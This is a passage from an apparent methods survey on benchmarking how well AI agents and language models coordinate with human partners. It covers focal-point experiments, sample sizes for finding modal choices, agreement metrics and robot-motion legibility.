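The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that such reasoning is not rational. An option that stands out gives a person a reason to choose it only if the other person will choose it too, and the other person is in the same position, so neither has a reason to. Geurts replies that people have limited rationality, and that it is rational for them to take each other's limits into account. Even if Gilbert is right, people do converge, and nobody could have deduced "red" from the rules of the game.

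The colour result is relevant to the five-card matching game that Benintendi and colleagues describe. If people also favoured a red card in that game, an agent that always picked it would match them far more often than the one time in five expected from random picking. But people may choose differently when they name a colour from memory than when they pick a card from the table. *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options* (2017) reports that people coordinated better when they could write down anything than when they had to choose from a fixed list. This was surprising because each rule people used to find a salient option would have produced more matches on the fixed list if everyone had followed it. People tended to use different rules for the two formats. If the agent will choose from a list, the people in the experiment should therefore choose from the same list.

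### Pick, guess and coordinate

Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues added a third instruction in *Explaining Focal Points* (2010). *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reuses their data and describes the design. About 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham answered multiple-choice questions, with a set of 14 for each city. Under "pick", participants just chose an answer. Under "guess", they guessed what a randomly paired participant would choose. Under "coordinate", they tried to give the same answer as their partner.

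The extra instruction helps to separate two theories of how people match. Under cognitive hierarchy theory, people start from what they would pick without much thought and reason a step or two from there. A person inclined towards an option supposes that others are too, and so chooses it. Answers under "coordinate" should then follow answers under "guess". Under the theory of team reasoning, each person asks which rule would work best if both partners followed it, and this can lead to an option that few people would pick or guess.

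Suppose the list contains three beach resorts and an industrial town. People asked to pick a place will mostly name a resort they would like to visit, and people asked to guess what others picked will expect this. But two people trying to match each other's answers do better by naming the town, because with the resorts they would still have to settle on the same one of three.

Aharon and colleagues had a language model sort the human choices by the kind of feature that made each one stand out. In Amsterdam, people favoured extreme options under both "pick" and "guess". Under "coordinate", they moved towards options that were, roughly, the only ones to lack something the others shared, and they matched more often. In Nottingham, people used most of the other kinds of feature but not that one. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that the Amsterdam results supported team reasoning, that the Nottingham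 results supported cognitive hierarchy theory, and that the way people reason depends on the context. Participants in the two cities answered different questions, so the contrast may not reflect a difference between Dutch and English people. Seven years later, in *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) still wrote that how people coordinate on focal points was not firmly established.

"Coordinate" is the right instruction when the agent's partner will know that the two of them have to match. People in Amsterdam tended to choose a different kind of option when told to guess than when they had to match, even though "guess" asks about expectations directly. "Pick" is right when the person is not thinking about a partner. A household robot looking for the scissors, for example, needs data on where people put scissors when they aren't thinking about anyone else. Guesses are still worth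 collecting in that case, because comparing them with the picks shows how well people know one another's habits.

The wording can vary in many more ways than these three. Wolff (2017) measured salience in nine ways to try to explain how people play a hide-and-seek game. The first three measures left out any description of the game. A report of human choices is therefore hard to interpret unless it includes the exact instructions.

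### Asking what is appropriate

Choices are a poor guide to expectations when people gain by not doing what is expected. A driver who pushes into a line of traffic, for example, knows that the others expect him to wait. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) introduced a method that suits such cases. Participants read about a situation and rate how socially appropriate each possible action would be, and they earn money if their rating is the most common one. This gives them a reason to report what they think the group considers appropriate, rather than their own opinion.

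Krupka and Weber applied the method to the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Dictators do not need to match anyone, and their choices reflect greed as well as their sense of what is proper. The ratings, combined with a concern for money, predicted changes in behaviour across several variants of the game that most theories of social preferences could not explain. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) collected ratings separately from dictators, recipients and disinterested outsiders, and found them stable across the three groups. This suggests that ratings used to test agents can come from people with no stake in the situation.

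Ratings also provide data on actions that people rarely take. If 50 people say what they would do on meeting a robot in a corridor, most will name a side to pass on, but ratings can also show what they think of a robot that stops suddenly, backs away or speeds up to get through first.

Ratings of appropriateness do not help when several options are equally proper. In the lever game, for example, no lever is inappropriate. Where pedestrians have no settled rule, keeping left may get the same rating as keeping right, and a robot that keeps bumping into people would then score well. The rating task is also a coordination game, so participants may choose one end of the scale just because it stands out. Reversing the scale for half the participants would reveal some of this effect.

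### When the partner is a machine

The answers that Mehta and colleagues collected show how people choose when they coordinate with other people. When people coordinate with a machine, their beliefs about machines, such as that automated assistants never redial, could change any of these choices.

Researchers who test machines against old human data assume that people choose the same way with a machine as with another person. Aharon and colleagues, for example, used a game called the Bargaining Table, in which two players each divide the disks on a board between themselves and are penalized for each disk they disagree about. They paired a language model's assignments with those that students had made for a study published in 2020. The students chose before that model existed, so their choices cannot reflect expectations about it.

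Random assignment can test whether people choose differently when their partner is a computer program. All participants get the same questions and the same payment for a match, but half are told that their partner is another participant and half that it is a program. The program should exist and answer the questions, so that the instructions are true. The instructions should also say what kind of program it is, because people may expect different answers from a language model trained on human writing than from a simple script.

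If the same option leads by a similar margin among people matched with people and people matched with an agent, data from the first group are enough. If a different option leads, an agent that copies what people do with each other will choose the wrong option when it plays with people. Small groups can easily miss such a difference. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two shares near one half is about 10 percentage points, so even a fall from 60 to 40 per cent is only two standard errors. With 500 in each group, it is about 3 points. People's expectations of machines may also shift as they get used to them, so data on people matched with agents may go out of date sooner than data on people matched with people.

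### Whom to ask, and how to present the options

A researcher has to specify both who answers and whom participants think they are matching. Schelling asked people in New Haven where they would meet someone in New York, and many chose Grand Central, where their trains arrived. People who usually arrive by air might have chosen somewhere else.

*When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022) varied whom participants had to match. Participants born in and outside the United States rated two scenarios about tipping and punctuality, where norms differ between countries. Some had to match the ratings of a random person from the same university, and others had to match those of a person selected by birthplace. Someone who knows both sets of norms can give different ratings in the two cases without changing her own habits. The instruction "match another player" is likewise too vague for Hanabi,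 because a member of the online community that teaches a system of conventions would probably interpret a fellow member's hint differently from a beginner's.

When the partners have to do different things, the researcher also needs to record each person's role. Lewis reported that in his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where local calls were cut off after three minutes, the original caller rang back. If 50 callers and 50 people who received calls all follow this convention, the pooled answers are 50 for ringing back and 50 for waiting, as if there were no convention. Sorting the answers by role shows that every caller chose to ring back and everyone who received a call chose to wait.

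The order of the options can matter as much as their content. The phrase "heads or tails" puts heads first, so we cannot tell from Schelling's result alone whether the word or its position attracted people. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose option A when it comes first and 40 per cent when it comes second. A researcher who always lists A first will report a clear preference for A. If each order is used half the time, 55 per cent of people choose A and 65 per cent choose whichever option comes first.

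Partners can coordinate by position if they both see the list in the same order. Shuffling the list separately for each participant prevents this. If participants don't know about the shuffling, some will still rely on position, and if they do know, they will look for another cue. It is better to show both members of a pair the same order, vary the order between pairs, and record the name and position of every choice. The same applies to arbitrary labels such as colours and letters. For example, if the researcher moves a star from the second lever to the seventh and people still choose the second, the star was not the reason for their choice.

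### Telling a mode from noise

Even a perfectly designed experiment can name the wrong modal choice if too few people take part. Suppose 50 people answer a question, 20 choose option A, 16 choose option B, and the remaining 14 choose something else. If A and B were equally popular, each of the 36 people who chose one of them would be like a coin toss. The difference between counts *a* and *b* would then have a standard deviation of √(*a* + *b*), and the test statistic is

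*z* = (*a* − *b*) / √(*a* + *b*).

When 20 people choose one option and 16 choose another, the difference between the counts divided by the square root of their sum is 4/6, or about 0.67. A fair coin tossed 36 times splits at least as unevenly as 20 to 16 about 62 per cent of the time, so these data do not settle which option is most common in the population. If the other 14 people all chose option C, it could also be the most common.

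With 500 people and the same shares, 200 choose A and 160 choose B. The difference is 40 and its standard deviation is about 19, so *z* is 2.1. A fair coin tossed 360 times gives a split this uneven only about 4 per cent of the time, which is strong evidence that A is more popular. Some doubt remains because the researcher chose to test A and B after seeing that they led. Even among equally popular options, one will come top by luck, and the formula doesn't account for that. The researcher can instead use a small pilot study to identify the leading options, then test them on a fresh sample.

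Researchers need a larger sample when the gap between two options is smaller. If 40 per cent of the population would choose one option and 32 per cent another, the less popular option will come out ahead in about 23 per cent of samples of 50 people, and in less than 2 per cent of samples of 500. A researcher needs about 870 people for an 80 per cent chance of finding a difference that is significant at the 5 per cent level. If the true shares are 50 and 30 per cent, 150 people are enough.

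Applied to the colours in the experiment by Mehta and colleagues, the test shows that people choose red more often when they need to match, but not that they prefer a different colour when they choose freely. Among people trying to match, red led blue by about 53 to 25 (*z* = 3.2), and the rise in red's share from 33 to 59 per cent is also well beyond chance. Among people who chose freely, blue led red by only about 34 to 29 (*z* = 0.6), so red might have been the favourite all along.

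### When there are two modes

If a larger sample confirms that two options are about equally popular, the researcher should check whether the participants include two groups with different habits. For example, if 40 per cent of people choose A and 40 per cent choose B, 80 per cent of experienced players may be choosing A and 80 per cent of beginners B. An agent that can tell the groups apart could match its partner 80 per cent of the time, so each group needs its own benchmark. Differences in nationality, role or the order of the options can produce the same pattern. But a researcher who tries enough variables will find some split that looks convincing by chance, and should therefore test any grouping found this way on a fresh sample.

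If no grouping explains the tie, an agent matches 40 per cent of people whether it always picks A, always picks B or tosses a coin between them. Marking either answer wrong would be arbitrary, so the researcher should accept both and record the tie before testing any agent. Leaving out tied questions would make people seem to agree more than they do.

Unequal payoffs can make one of two options better even when people choose both equally often. In Lewis's game with the penalty of −26, an even split between A and B gives A an average payoff of −11.5 and B an average payoff of 0.5, so the agent should choose B.

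## Scoring an agent's agreement with human choices

Once a researcher knows what share of people choose each option, they can give an agent the same questions and instructions. The agent should answer each question many times, because language models and many trained agents don't always choose the same option. Several methods can turn the two sets of answers into a score, and they can rank the same agents differently.

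### From human shares to a score

Let *h<sub>j</sub>* be the share of people who choose option *j*, and *a<sub>j</sub>* the share of the agent's answers that are *j*. The simplest score is modal agreement, the rate at which the agent gives the most common human choice. It gives no credit for any other option. If 41 per cent of people go to one restaurant and 39 per cent to another, an agent that always goes to the second scores zero, although it meets almost as many people as an agent with a perfect score.

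The chance that the agent matches a randomly drawn person takes every option into account:

M = Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>j</sub>h<sub>j</sub>.

M is an average of the human shares, weighted by how often the agent chooses each option, so it cannot exceed the largest share, max *h<sub>j</sub>*. An agent reaches this ceiling by always choosing the most popular option among people. Dividing M by the ceiling gives the fraction of achievable matches that the agent gets, so the agent is not penalized for human disagreement. In a single-move game, this fraction is the best-response proximity.

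The example question has three options, which 50, 30 and 20 per cent of people choose. For each option, the last column of the table takes the smaller of the agent's share, *a<sub>j</sub>*, and the human share, *h<sub>j</sub>*, and adds these up. The total is 1 when the agent chooses the options in exactly the same proportions as people do.

| Agent's rule | Modal agreement | M | M ÷ ceiling | Resemblance to people |
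|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the first option | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Copy the human shares | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Choose at random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Always choose the second option | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The agent that copies the human shares scores 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, which is also the chance that two people match each other. The agent that always chooses the mode matches people half the time, more often than they match one another. A human proxy, which is meant to resemble people, should therefore copy the shares, while a partner, which is meant to coordinate with them, should choose the mode. An engineer can build either from one model trained on human answers, by sampling from the model's probabilities for the proxy or always taking the most probable answer for the partner.

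Using M assumes that every match has the same payoff and that the partners must do the same thing. More generally, if *u*(*i*, *j*) is the payoff when the agent chooses *i* and the person chooses *j*, the agent's expected payoff with a random person is Σ<sub>i,j</sub> a<sub>i</sub>h<sub>j</sub>u(i, j). For example, suppose a telephone call drops, and reconnecting has a payoff of 1 and failing to reconnect has a payoff of 0. If the agent waits, its expected payoff is the share of people in the other role who call back.

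M divided by its ceiling misleads when people split evenly, because every agent then scores 1. A researcher can instead subtract 1/*k*, the score for random choice among *k* options, from both M and the ceiling before dividing. In the example, always choosing the mode still scores 1, random choice scores 0, copying people scores 0.28, and always choosing the second option scores −0.20. If people split evenly, the denominator is zero, which shows that the question cannot distinguish between agents.

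The ceiling also tends to be too high in small samples, because some option leads by luck. If five options are equally popular and 50 people answer, the leading option will get about 27 per cent of the answers on average, though its true share is 20 per cent. Measuring the leading option's share in a fresh sample avoids this bias.

### The coordination index

Studies of focal points often report the coordination index instead. If *m<sub>j</sub>* of the *n* answers in a group go to option *j*, the index is

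CI = Σ<sub>j</sub> m<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>j</sub> − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

which is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the group are the same. The normalised index multiplies this by the number of options, so random choice scores 1 on average and unanimity scores *k*. If 50 people split 25, 15 and 10 over three options, the index is 0.37 and the normalised index is 1.10.

Both versions measure agreement within one group. If everyone chooses A and every copy of an agent chooses B, the people and the agent each get the highest possible index, but M is zero. The agent in the table that always chooses the second option would also get the highest possible index, although it matches people less often than random choice does.

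### Language models on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

Aharon and colleagues asked more than 20 language models the 14 Amsterdam questions and the 14 Nottingham questions, with the same three instructions that people had received. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders of the options. The table gives the normalised index, averaged over questions, for people and for two families of large models (three Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba).

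| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People agree much more when they have a reason to. The models agree nearly as much under "pick", where nothing depends on matching, as when matching matters, so most of their agreement seems to come from shared habits rather than attempts to coordinate.

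When Aharon and colleagues pooled these five models with two from OpenAI, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, people clearly did better than the models under "guess" and "coordinate" in Nottingham. Within a single model family, the gap mostly disappears, as the table shows. The models therefore did worse in Nottingham partly because models from different companies make different choices.

Using only three orders may also have inflated the models' scores. If the same three orders served all 90 runs, a model that always took the first option would choose the same option in all 30 runs with each order. With five options, its normalised index would average about 2.3, higher than people's average under "coordinate" in either city, yet it would match a person only one time in five. Aharon and colleagues report that models often did take the first option, reasoning that another model would too. A fresh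 order for every run would bring such a model's index down to 1. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by rotating the labels of the actions and reporting how much a model's score varies between rotations.

#### Where the models went wrong

On some of the Nottingham questions, people agreed strongly but the models chose differently. People who had to match each other's choices overwhelmingly picked money from a list of prizes that also included champagne, chocolate, nothing and a trophy. Their index was 4.33 out of 5. The models most often chose chocolate, and their index was 2.71. People mostly chose Florida from a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, but the models tended to choose whichever option was listed first. Many models chose 1979 from the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 because it is the only prime number.

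Aharon and colleagues then tried a "saliency" prompt, which advised the models to choose an option entirely different from the others. The index for the list of places reached 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88, but the models now favoured Ontario, the only place outside the United States. The index limits the possible share of the leading option, because the sum of squared shares must lie between the square of the largest share and the largest share itself. People's 2.88 means that roughly 58 to 76 per cent of them chose Florida, so an agent that always answers Ontario matches at most 42 per cent of them. For the prizes, the same prompt raised the models' index from 2.71 to 3.25, which would look like an improvement if judged by the index alone, but their favourite became "win nothing". At least 87 per cent of people must have chosen money, so "win nothing" matches at most 13 per cent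 of them.

To find a pattern in the errors, Aharon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort GPT-oss-120B's choices in the same way as the human choices. GPT-oss-120B's choices clustered on central options, such as the middle of a range, in Nottingham but were spread more evenly in Amsterdam. This pattern may well explain some of the failures, though it relies on GPT-5.2's classification of a single model's choices.

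#### More reasoning and the "culture" prompt

The two GPT-oss models can reason at a low, medium or high level. The higher levels did not clearly improve agreement and sometimes reduced it. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first item of a shuffled list anyway. With a prompt about local culture and high reasoning, it chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year, and red because it is the club's colour. Aharon and colleagues regard both answers as overthinking. But red was also the most common choice among people who had to match each other's answers in the experiment by Mehta and colleagues, so the model may have found the best answer for an odd reason.

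Results for newer models are mixed. Hayler and colleagues used a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and may switch on a light for a partner, who then guesses the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can also give up 5 points to show the partner the animal. Strangers do best by showing the animal, since they have never agreed what the light means. With more reasoning, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini coordinated worse because they more often wrongly assumed a shared convention, whereas Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 showed the animal more often.

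The "culture" prompt had the clearest effect. For "coordinate", it told the models that they were from the city in question and that their partner was a human from the same place. In Amsterdam, the index rose from 2.24 to 2.59 for Llama and from 1.92 to 2.80 for Qwen. In Nottingham, it rose from 2.50 to 2.66 for Llama and from 2.14 to 2.31 for Qwen. On a question about times of the week, the models had been split between two answers, but with this prompt they nearly always chose Saturday night, as most people did. The prompt did not help with Florida.

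The plain prompt described the partner as another language model, so the culture prompt changed both the stated partner and the hint about local habits. Testing a prompt that mentions a human partner but no city would show which change mattered.

### Agreement among models and agreement with people

Aharon and colleagues also tested more directly how well a model's choices match people's. They drew 50 answers from a pool that combined people's answers with GPT-oss-120B's, and compared the sample's normalised index with the index for 50 people alone. Under "coordinate" with the plain prompt, adding the model lowered the index by 0.54 in Amsterdam and by 0.87 in Nottingham.

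These figures limit how often the model can have matched people. If the pool is half human, a quarter of random pairs are two people, a quarter are two answers from the model, and half are one of each. With H for people's index, L for the model's and *k* for the number of options,

mixed index = ¼H + ¼L + ½kM.

In Nottingham, H is 2.18 and the mixed index is 2.18 − 0.87 = 1.31. L is at least about 1, because an agent agrees with itself at least as often as random choice would. *k*M is therefore at most 1.03, and random answers would score 1. The corresponding limit for Amsterdam is 1.20. If the model was fairly consistent, as most were, the true values are lower. On these questions, GPT-oss-120B matched people about as often as random answers would have, or less often.

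With the culture prompt, the loss shrank to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham, although some of this improvement could come from the model agreeing more with itself. Aharon and colleagues write that the prompt brought the models up to human performance or beyond, but they are referring to agreement among the models. Adding the model to a group of people in Nottingham still made the group less likely to agree. For GPT 5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the paper reports only the index within a group, so it is unclear how well these newer models match people.

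#### A larger comparison with open questions

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put 12 open questions, such as naming a colour or a city, to 301 people in the United States and 16 language models. When they had to match, two people gave the same answer 31 per cent of the time, two copies of one model 72 per cent, and two different models 53 per cent. When nothing depended on matching, people still agreed 14 per cent of the time and copies of a model 58 per cent. The models agreed even more when set to vary their answers as little as possible, so this setting is another way to raise an index without learning anything about people.

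Ballestero and colleagues' formula for agreement between two groups is the same as M, but they apply it only to pairs of models. Their lists of the five most common answers, with the 16 models pooled, give a close estimate of M between models and people. Four of the 12 questions show the range of these estimates.

| Question | People's top answers (%) | Models' top answers (%) | M | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
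| Flower | rose 84, daisy 8 | rose 93.5, sunflower 3.8 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| City | New York 50, Paris 23 | Paris 53.3, New York 27.1 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Car manufacturer | Ford 47, Toyota 23 | Toyota 97.8, Ford 2.1 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Month | November 36, January 29 | January 51.0, July 15.0 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

People and models had the same most common answer on only four of the 12 questions (blue, rose, pizza and honesty). Over all 12, M averages about 0.30 and the ceiling about 0.49. A model drawn at random from the 16 matches a person about as often as another person would, but only about 60 per cent as often as it could. The models' agreement with one another is a poor guide to their agreement with people. Almost all the models answered Toyota, for example, but fewer than a quarter of people did.

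The people took part on 24 November, which probably explains why so many of them chose November. A model that is not given the date cannot use that cue, and a benchmark built from these answers would mark an agent wrong if it was tested in March and chose March.

Ballestero and colleagues also told the models that their partner was "another person". Agreement between copies of a model hardly changed, but it doesn't measure whether the answers moved closer to people's.

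Other recent studies measure only agreement among models. *Can LLMs Coordinate?* gave 75 short prompts to five models, and the best, GPT-5, matched 1.84 of the other four on average. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found coordination rates between 0.62 and 0.85 for 25 models in games against each other and against fixed strategies. Sinishaw and colleagues paired copies of 13 models and found that several of the smaller ones did well when they had to match but did almost as badly as possible when they had to choose different actions.

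#### Results with human partners

Aharon and colleagues calculated how a program would score against real people's choices in the Bargaining Table, the disk-dividing game. Two students together scored about 51 points over the set of games, and a student paired with a language model scored about 61. With a fixed rule that gives every disk to the nearer player, the score was 66 or 76, depending on the rule's seat. A fixed rule can thus be a better partner for people than another person, just as always choosing the most common human answer scores higher than choosing each answer as often as people do.

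Aharon and colleagues also had a model predict where 65 missing hikers had been found, using a map centred on the point where the search began. The hikers were not trying to match anybody, so this task resembles "pick" more than "coordinate". The best of four prompts about human behaviour and conspicuous terrain reduced the average error by only 11 metres overall. In the 36 cases where the hiker ended up near a conspicuous feature, it reduced the error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. But identifying those cases required knowing where the hiker was found, which a rescue team would not know in advance.

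There is some evidence that people choose differently when their partner is a machine. Schneier on Security's *Human Trust of AI Agents* quotes the abstract of a laboratory experiment in which people playing a guessing game chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against humans. That game is competitive, so the size of the effect in matching games is unknown.

### Agents that ignore labels

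On a question whose *k* options differ only in their labels, a symmetry-invariant agent has to choose at random, so its M is 1/*k* regardless of what people choose. On the question about prizes, it would match 20 per cent of people, while an agent that always said "money" would match at least 87 per cent.

Such an agent does well when the payoffs single out one option and people notice. In the lever game of Hu and colleagues, for example, the Other-Play agent's M would be the share of people who pull the 0.9 lever. In the variant where one lever is worth 1.01 and another is marked by a red arrow, Hayler and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 chose the marked lever in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff. We can't tell which model would coordinate better with people without knowing what share of people choose each lever.

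Hayler and colleagues had language models write policies as programs for another small game. The programs coordinated almost perfectly by pairing A with 1 and C with 2, while methods that ignore labels choose a safe option with a lower reward. When the payoffs instead favoured pairing A with 2, some of the programs kept to alphabetical order and missed the best solution, which methods that ignore labels find easily.

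The best evidence that reading labels brings agents closer to people comes from Hint-Guess, a game in which one player uses a card as a hint and the other guesses which card it refers to. Language models that chose their moves directly scored as well as people had in an earlier study and used the same strategies. One was mutual exclusivity, children's assumption that an unfamiliar word names the object they have no word for yet. When the models wrote programs instead, the programs relied on sorting and list positions and scored poorly. Because a model can follow people's conventions in one format but not another, researchers should test it in the format people will encounter.

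### Whether one-shot questions predict longer tasks

Longer tasks, such as a game of Hanabi, differ from naming a colour because partners can see each other's moves, build on precedent and repair a mismatch. Some conventions also exist only over several rounds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a repeated game in which two players want to match but prefer different options. People usually come to take turns, whereas GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round. A single-round question could not have revealed that difference. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play with each other and with people, and found that the models did well in games that reward self-interest but poorly in those that call for coordination. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini,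 Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) found the models more erratic than people in a group game where everyone had the same goal.

A high score on one-shot questions therefore does not establish that an agent will follow people's conventions in a longer task, but a low score is still informative. When Hayler and colleagues moved from the cat-and-dog game to a small version of Hanabi, most failures again came from players assuming conventions that their partners did not share. For example, the player receiving a hint often assumed that they should eventually play every hinted card, while the player giving it was not following that rule. Some resemblance between the failures in the two games was to be expected, because all the partners were language models and the cat-and-dog game is a simplification of Hanabi.

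Longer tasks also contain one-shot problems, because partners have no history to guide their first move. In a corridor, they may not have time for a second move. How much early mismatches matter depends on whether the partners can recover from them. An agent that matches its partner on 90 per cent of decisions will get through 20 independent decisions without a mismatch only 12 per cent of the time. That is harmless if each mismatch delays the partners by a second and both can see it, but not if one mismatch ends the game.

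The questions can also come from the task itself. A researcher can stop a game of Hanabi at a chosen position, ask people what they would do next, and calculate M from their answers. The score then covers the conventions of that game instead of colours and cities. However, each position needs its own sample of people, and a 50-card deck produces far more positions than anyone could test.

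## Asking people to predict an agent's moves and infer its intentions

M compares an agent's choices with people's own choices, so it doesn't measure what people expect of the agent. Those expectations matter because people who know about an agent's odd habit can allow for it. For example, callers who know that an automated assistant never redials after a dropped call can ring back themselves. A researcher can measure these expectations by pausing the action and asking people what the agent will do next, or what it is trying to do.

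### From goal to action and from action to goal

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) treats predicting a robot's motion and working out its goal as inferences in opposite directions. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal quickly and confidently infers it from the motion so far.

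The longer journal version, by Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assumes that people expect a robot to be efficient. Let C be the cost they expect it to keep low, such as the length of its path. The predictability score of a path is then exp(−C), so longer paths are exponentially less predictable. For legibility, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a goal G after the observer has seen part of the path:

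P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) P(G).

Roughly, P(path so far | G) shrinks exponentially with the distance that this path adds to the robot's whole trip to G.

Suppose a robot's hand starts ten units in front of two bottles, which stand one unit to the left and one unit to the right of the centre line. If the hand reaches straight for the right-hand bottle, it is only half a unit off the centre line at the halfway point, and going from there to the left-hand bottle would add just 0.2 units to the direct route there. If both bottles were equally likely at first, an observer should now give the right-hand one a probability of 55 per cent. If the hand instead swings out to three units right of the centre line by the halfway point, the detour is about one unit longer for the left-hand bottle than for the right-hand one, and the probability rises to 73 per cent. This path makes the goal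 clearer, but it is 1.17 units longer than the direct one, so its predictability score is only 31 per cent as high.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested this conflict with 432 people, who saw a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human actor reach for one of two objects by a direct or exaggerated path. To measure predictability, they told people the goal, had them draw the path they expected, then showed them the video and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how well it matched. To measure legibility, they had other people stop the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored zero, and a correct guess scored more the earlier it came.

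On average, people rated the direct path 0.8 points closer to what they expected than the exaggerated path. The exaggerated path scored higher for legibility, 6.75 against 5.73, and random guessing would have scored about 2.5. Both effects were small, each accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation. The predictability result was clear for the dot. The paper also reports it for the human actor, but the printed *p*-value is 0.28, which would not be significant and may be a misprint.

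For HERB, the exaggerated path matched people's expectations at least as well as the direct one. The researchers asked five new people how they expected HERB to reach for the object and got five different answers. One person thought its big hand would knock over the other object unless it came from the side, and another thought it could only move one joint at a time. A formula based on one cost function can't represent all these expectations, which is a good reason to ask people instead.

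In a further experiment with 297 people, legibility rose as the dot's path became more exaggerated, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw the first half of a path. Those who saw the most extreme version were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither object. Within reasonable limits, though, legibility seems to be worth some loss of predictability. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) found that people worked more fluently with a robot that moved legibly than with one that moved predictably.

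#### Inferring a convention

In a game like Hanabi, both players already know the goal, and what the observer has to infer is the convention. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) extends legibility in this direction. It counts behaviour as legible if it helps an observer tell which policy the agent is following, out of those the observer is considering. If *c* is a convention, the same use of Bayes' rule gives

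P(c | moves so far) ∝ P(c) × Π<sub>t</sub> P(move<sub>t</sub> | situation<sub>t</sub>, c).

Suppose a person thinks a hint about red is equally likely to mean "play this card" or "save this card". In the current position, a player using the first convention would give the hint 60 per cent of the time, and a player using the second would give it 20 per cent. After seeing the hint, the person should consider "play" three times as likely as "save". *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) describes a version of legibility that an observer can work out from the current situation and action alone, which suits a test built around single hints.

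A researcher should therefore ask players two questions about hints: "Which hint will your partner give?" to test predictability, and "What does your partner want you to do?" to test legibility. A player may correctly predict a red hint and still misread it. An experienced player might well make this mistake with an Other-Play agent, which uses some colour hints to mean "save this card".

Scoring people's answers about what a move means requires a correct answer, but a trained neural network may have no explicit intention to look up. One solution is to use the partner's response that earns the most points when the agent continues the game. If the agent's red hint leads to the best results when its partner saves the card, then "save" is the correct answer.

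### How to ask

The basic procedure is to choose a situation, show people what led up to it, and record their prediction before revealing the agent's move. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) used this procedure in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, with 86 people and a program that plays noughts and crosses on a 36-square board, where four in a row wins. Participants first watched the program play three games. They then predicted four of its moves, choosing a row and a column for each, and had to submit each answer before they could step forward.

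The instructions have to make clear that people should predict what the agent will do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people guess how a language model will answer a yes-or-no question, and they are told to guess the model's answer even if they believe it is wrong. Without this instruction, a player asked to predict a Hanabi partner's move may name the move she would make herself.

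The researcher also has to define the next move strictly. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) tested how well language models predict a partner's actions in a shared physical task. An easier version of the test also accepted the action the partner was already carrying out. When only the next action counted, the models' accuracy at naming the type of action fell by 16 percentage points, a relative drop of more than a third. In Overcooked, a cook who is halfway to the pot with an onion is obviously going to the pot, so it is more informative to ask people for a prediction before the cook sets off.

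People can name one move or give a probability for each. Naming a move is quicker, but it hides doubt. If everyone thinks a robot has a 60 per cent chance of going left, everyone will name left, and the answers will look unanimous. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) used both formats with 37 people, who watched three hunters in a grid world. A hunter could catch a hare alone for one point or join another hunter to catch a stag and split 20 points. People used sliders to indicate who was cooperating with whom, and picked each hunter's next move from a list.

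Shum and colleagues compared these answers with two versions of a program that infers alliances. One version weighed all possible alliances by their probability, and the other used only the most likely one. The version that tracked uncertainty fitted the slider judgments clearly better, but was little better at matching the picked moves. Shum and colleagues attributed this to the answer format, because people who have to pick one move cannot show how sure they are.

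Asking for a prediction may change how people play, since it makes them think about their partner. This doesn't matter if the people answering are onlookers. If they are playing, the researcher can interrupt a randomly chosen half of the games to ask for predictions and check whether team scores differ between the two halves.

### Scoring the answers

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. It treats a hesitant correct guess the same as a confident one. When people give probabilities, the researcher should use a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. One such rule is the Brier score,

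B = Σ<sub>j</sub> (q<sub>j</sub> − o<sub>j</sub>)²,

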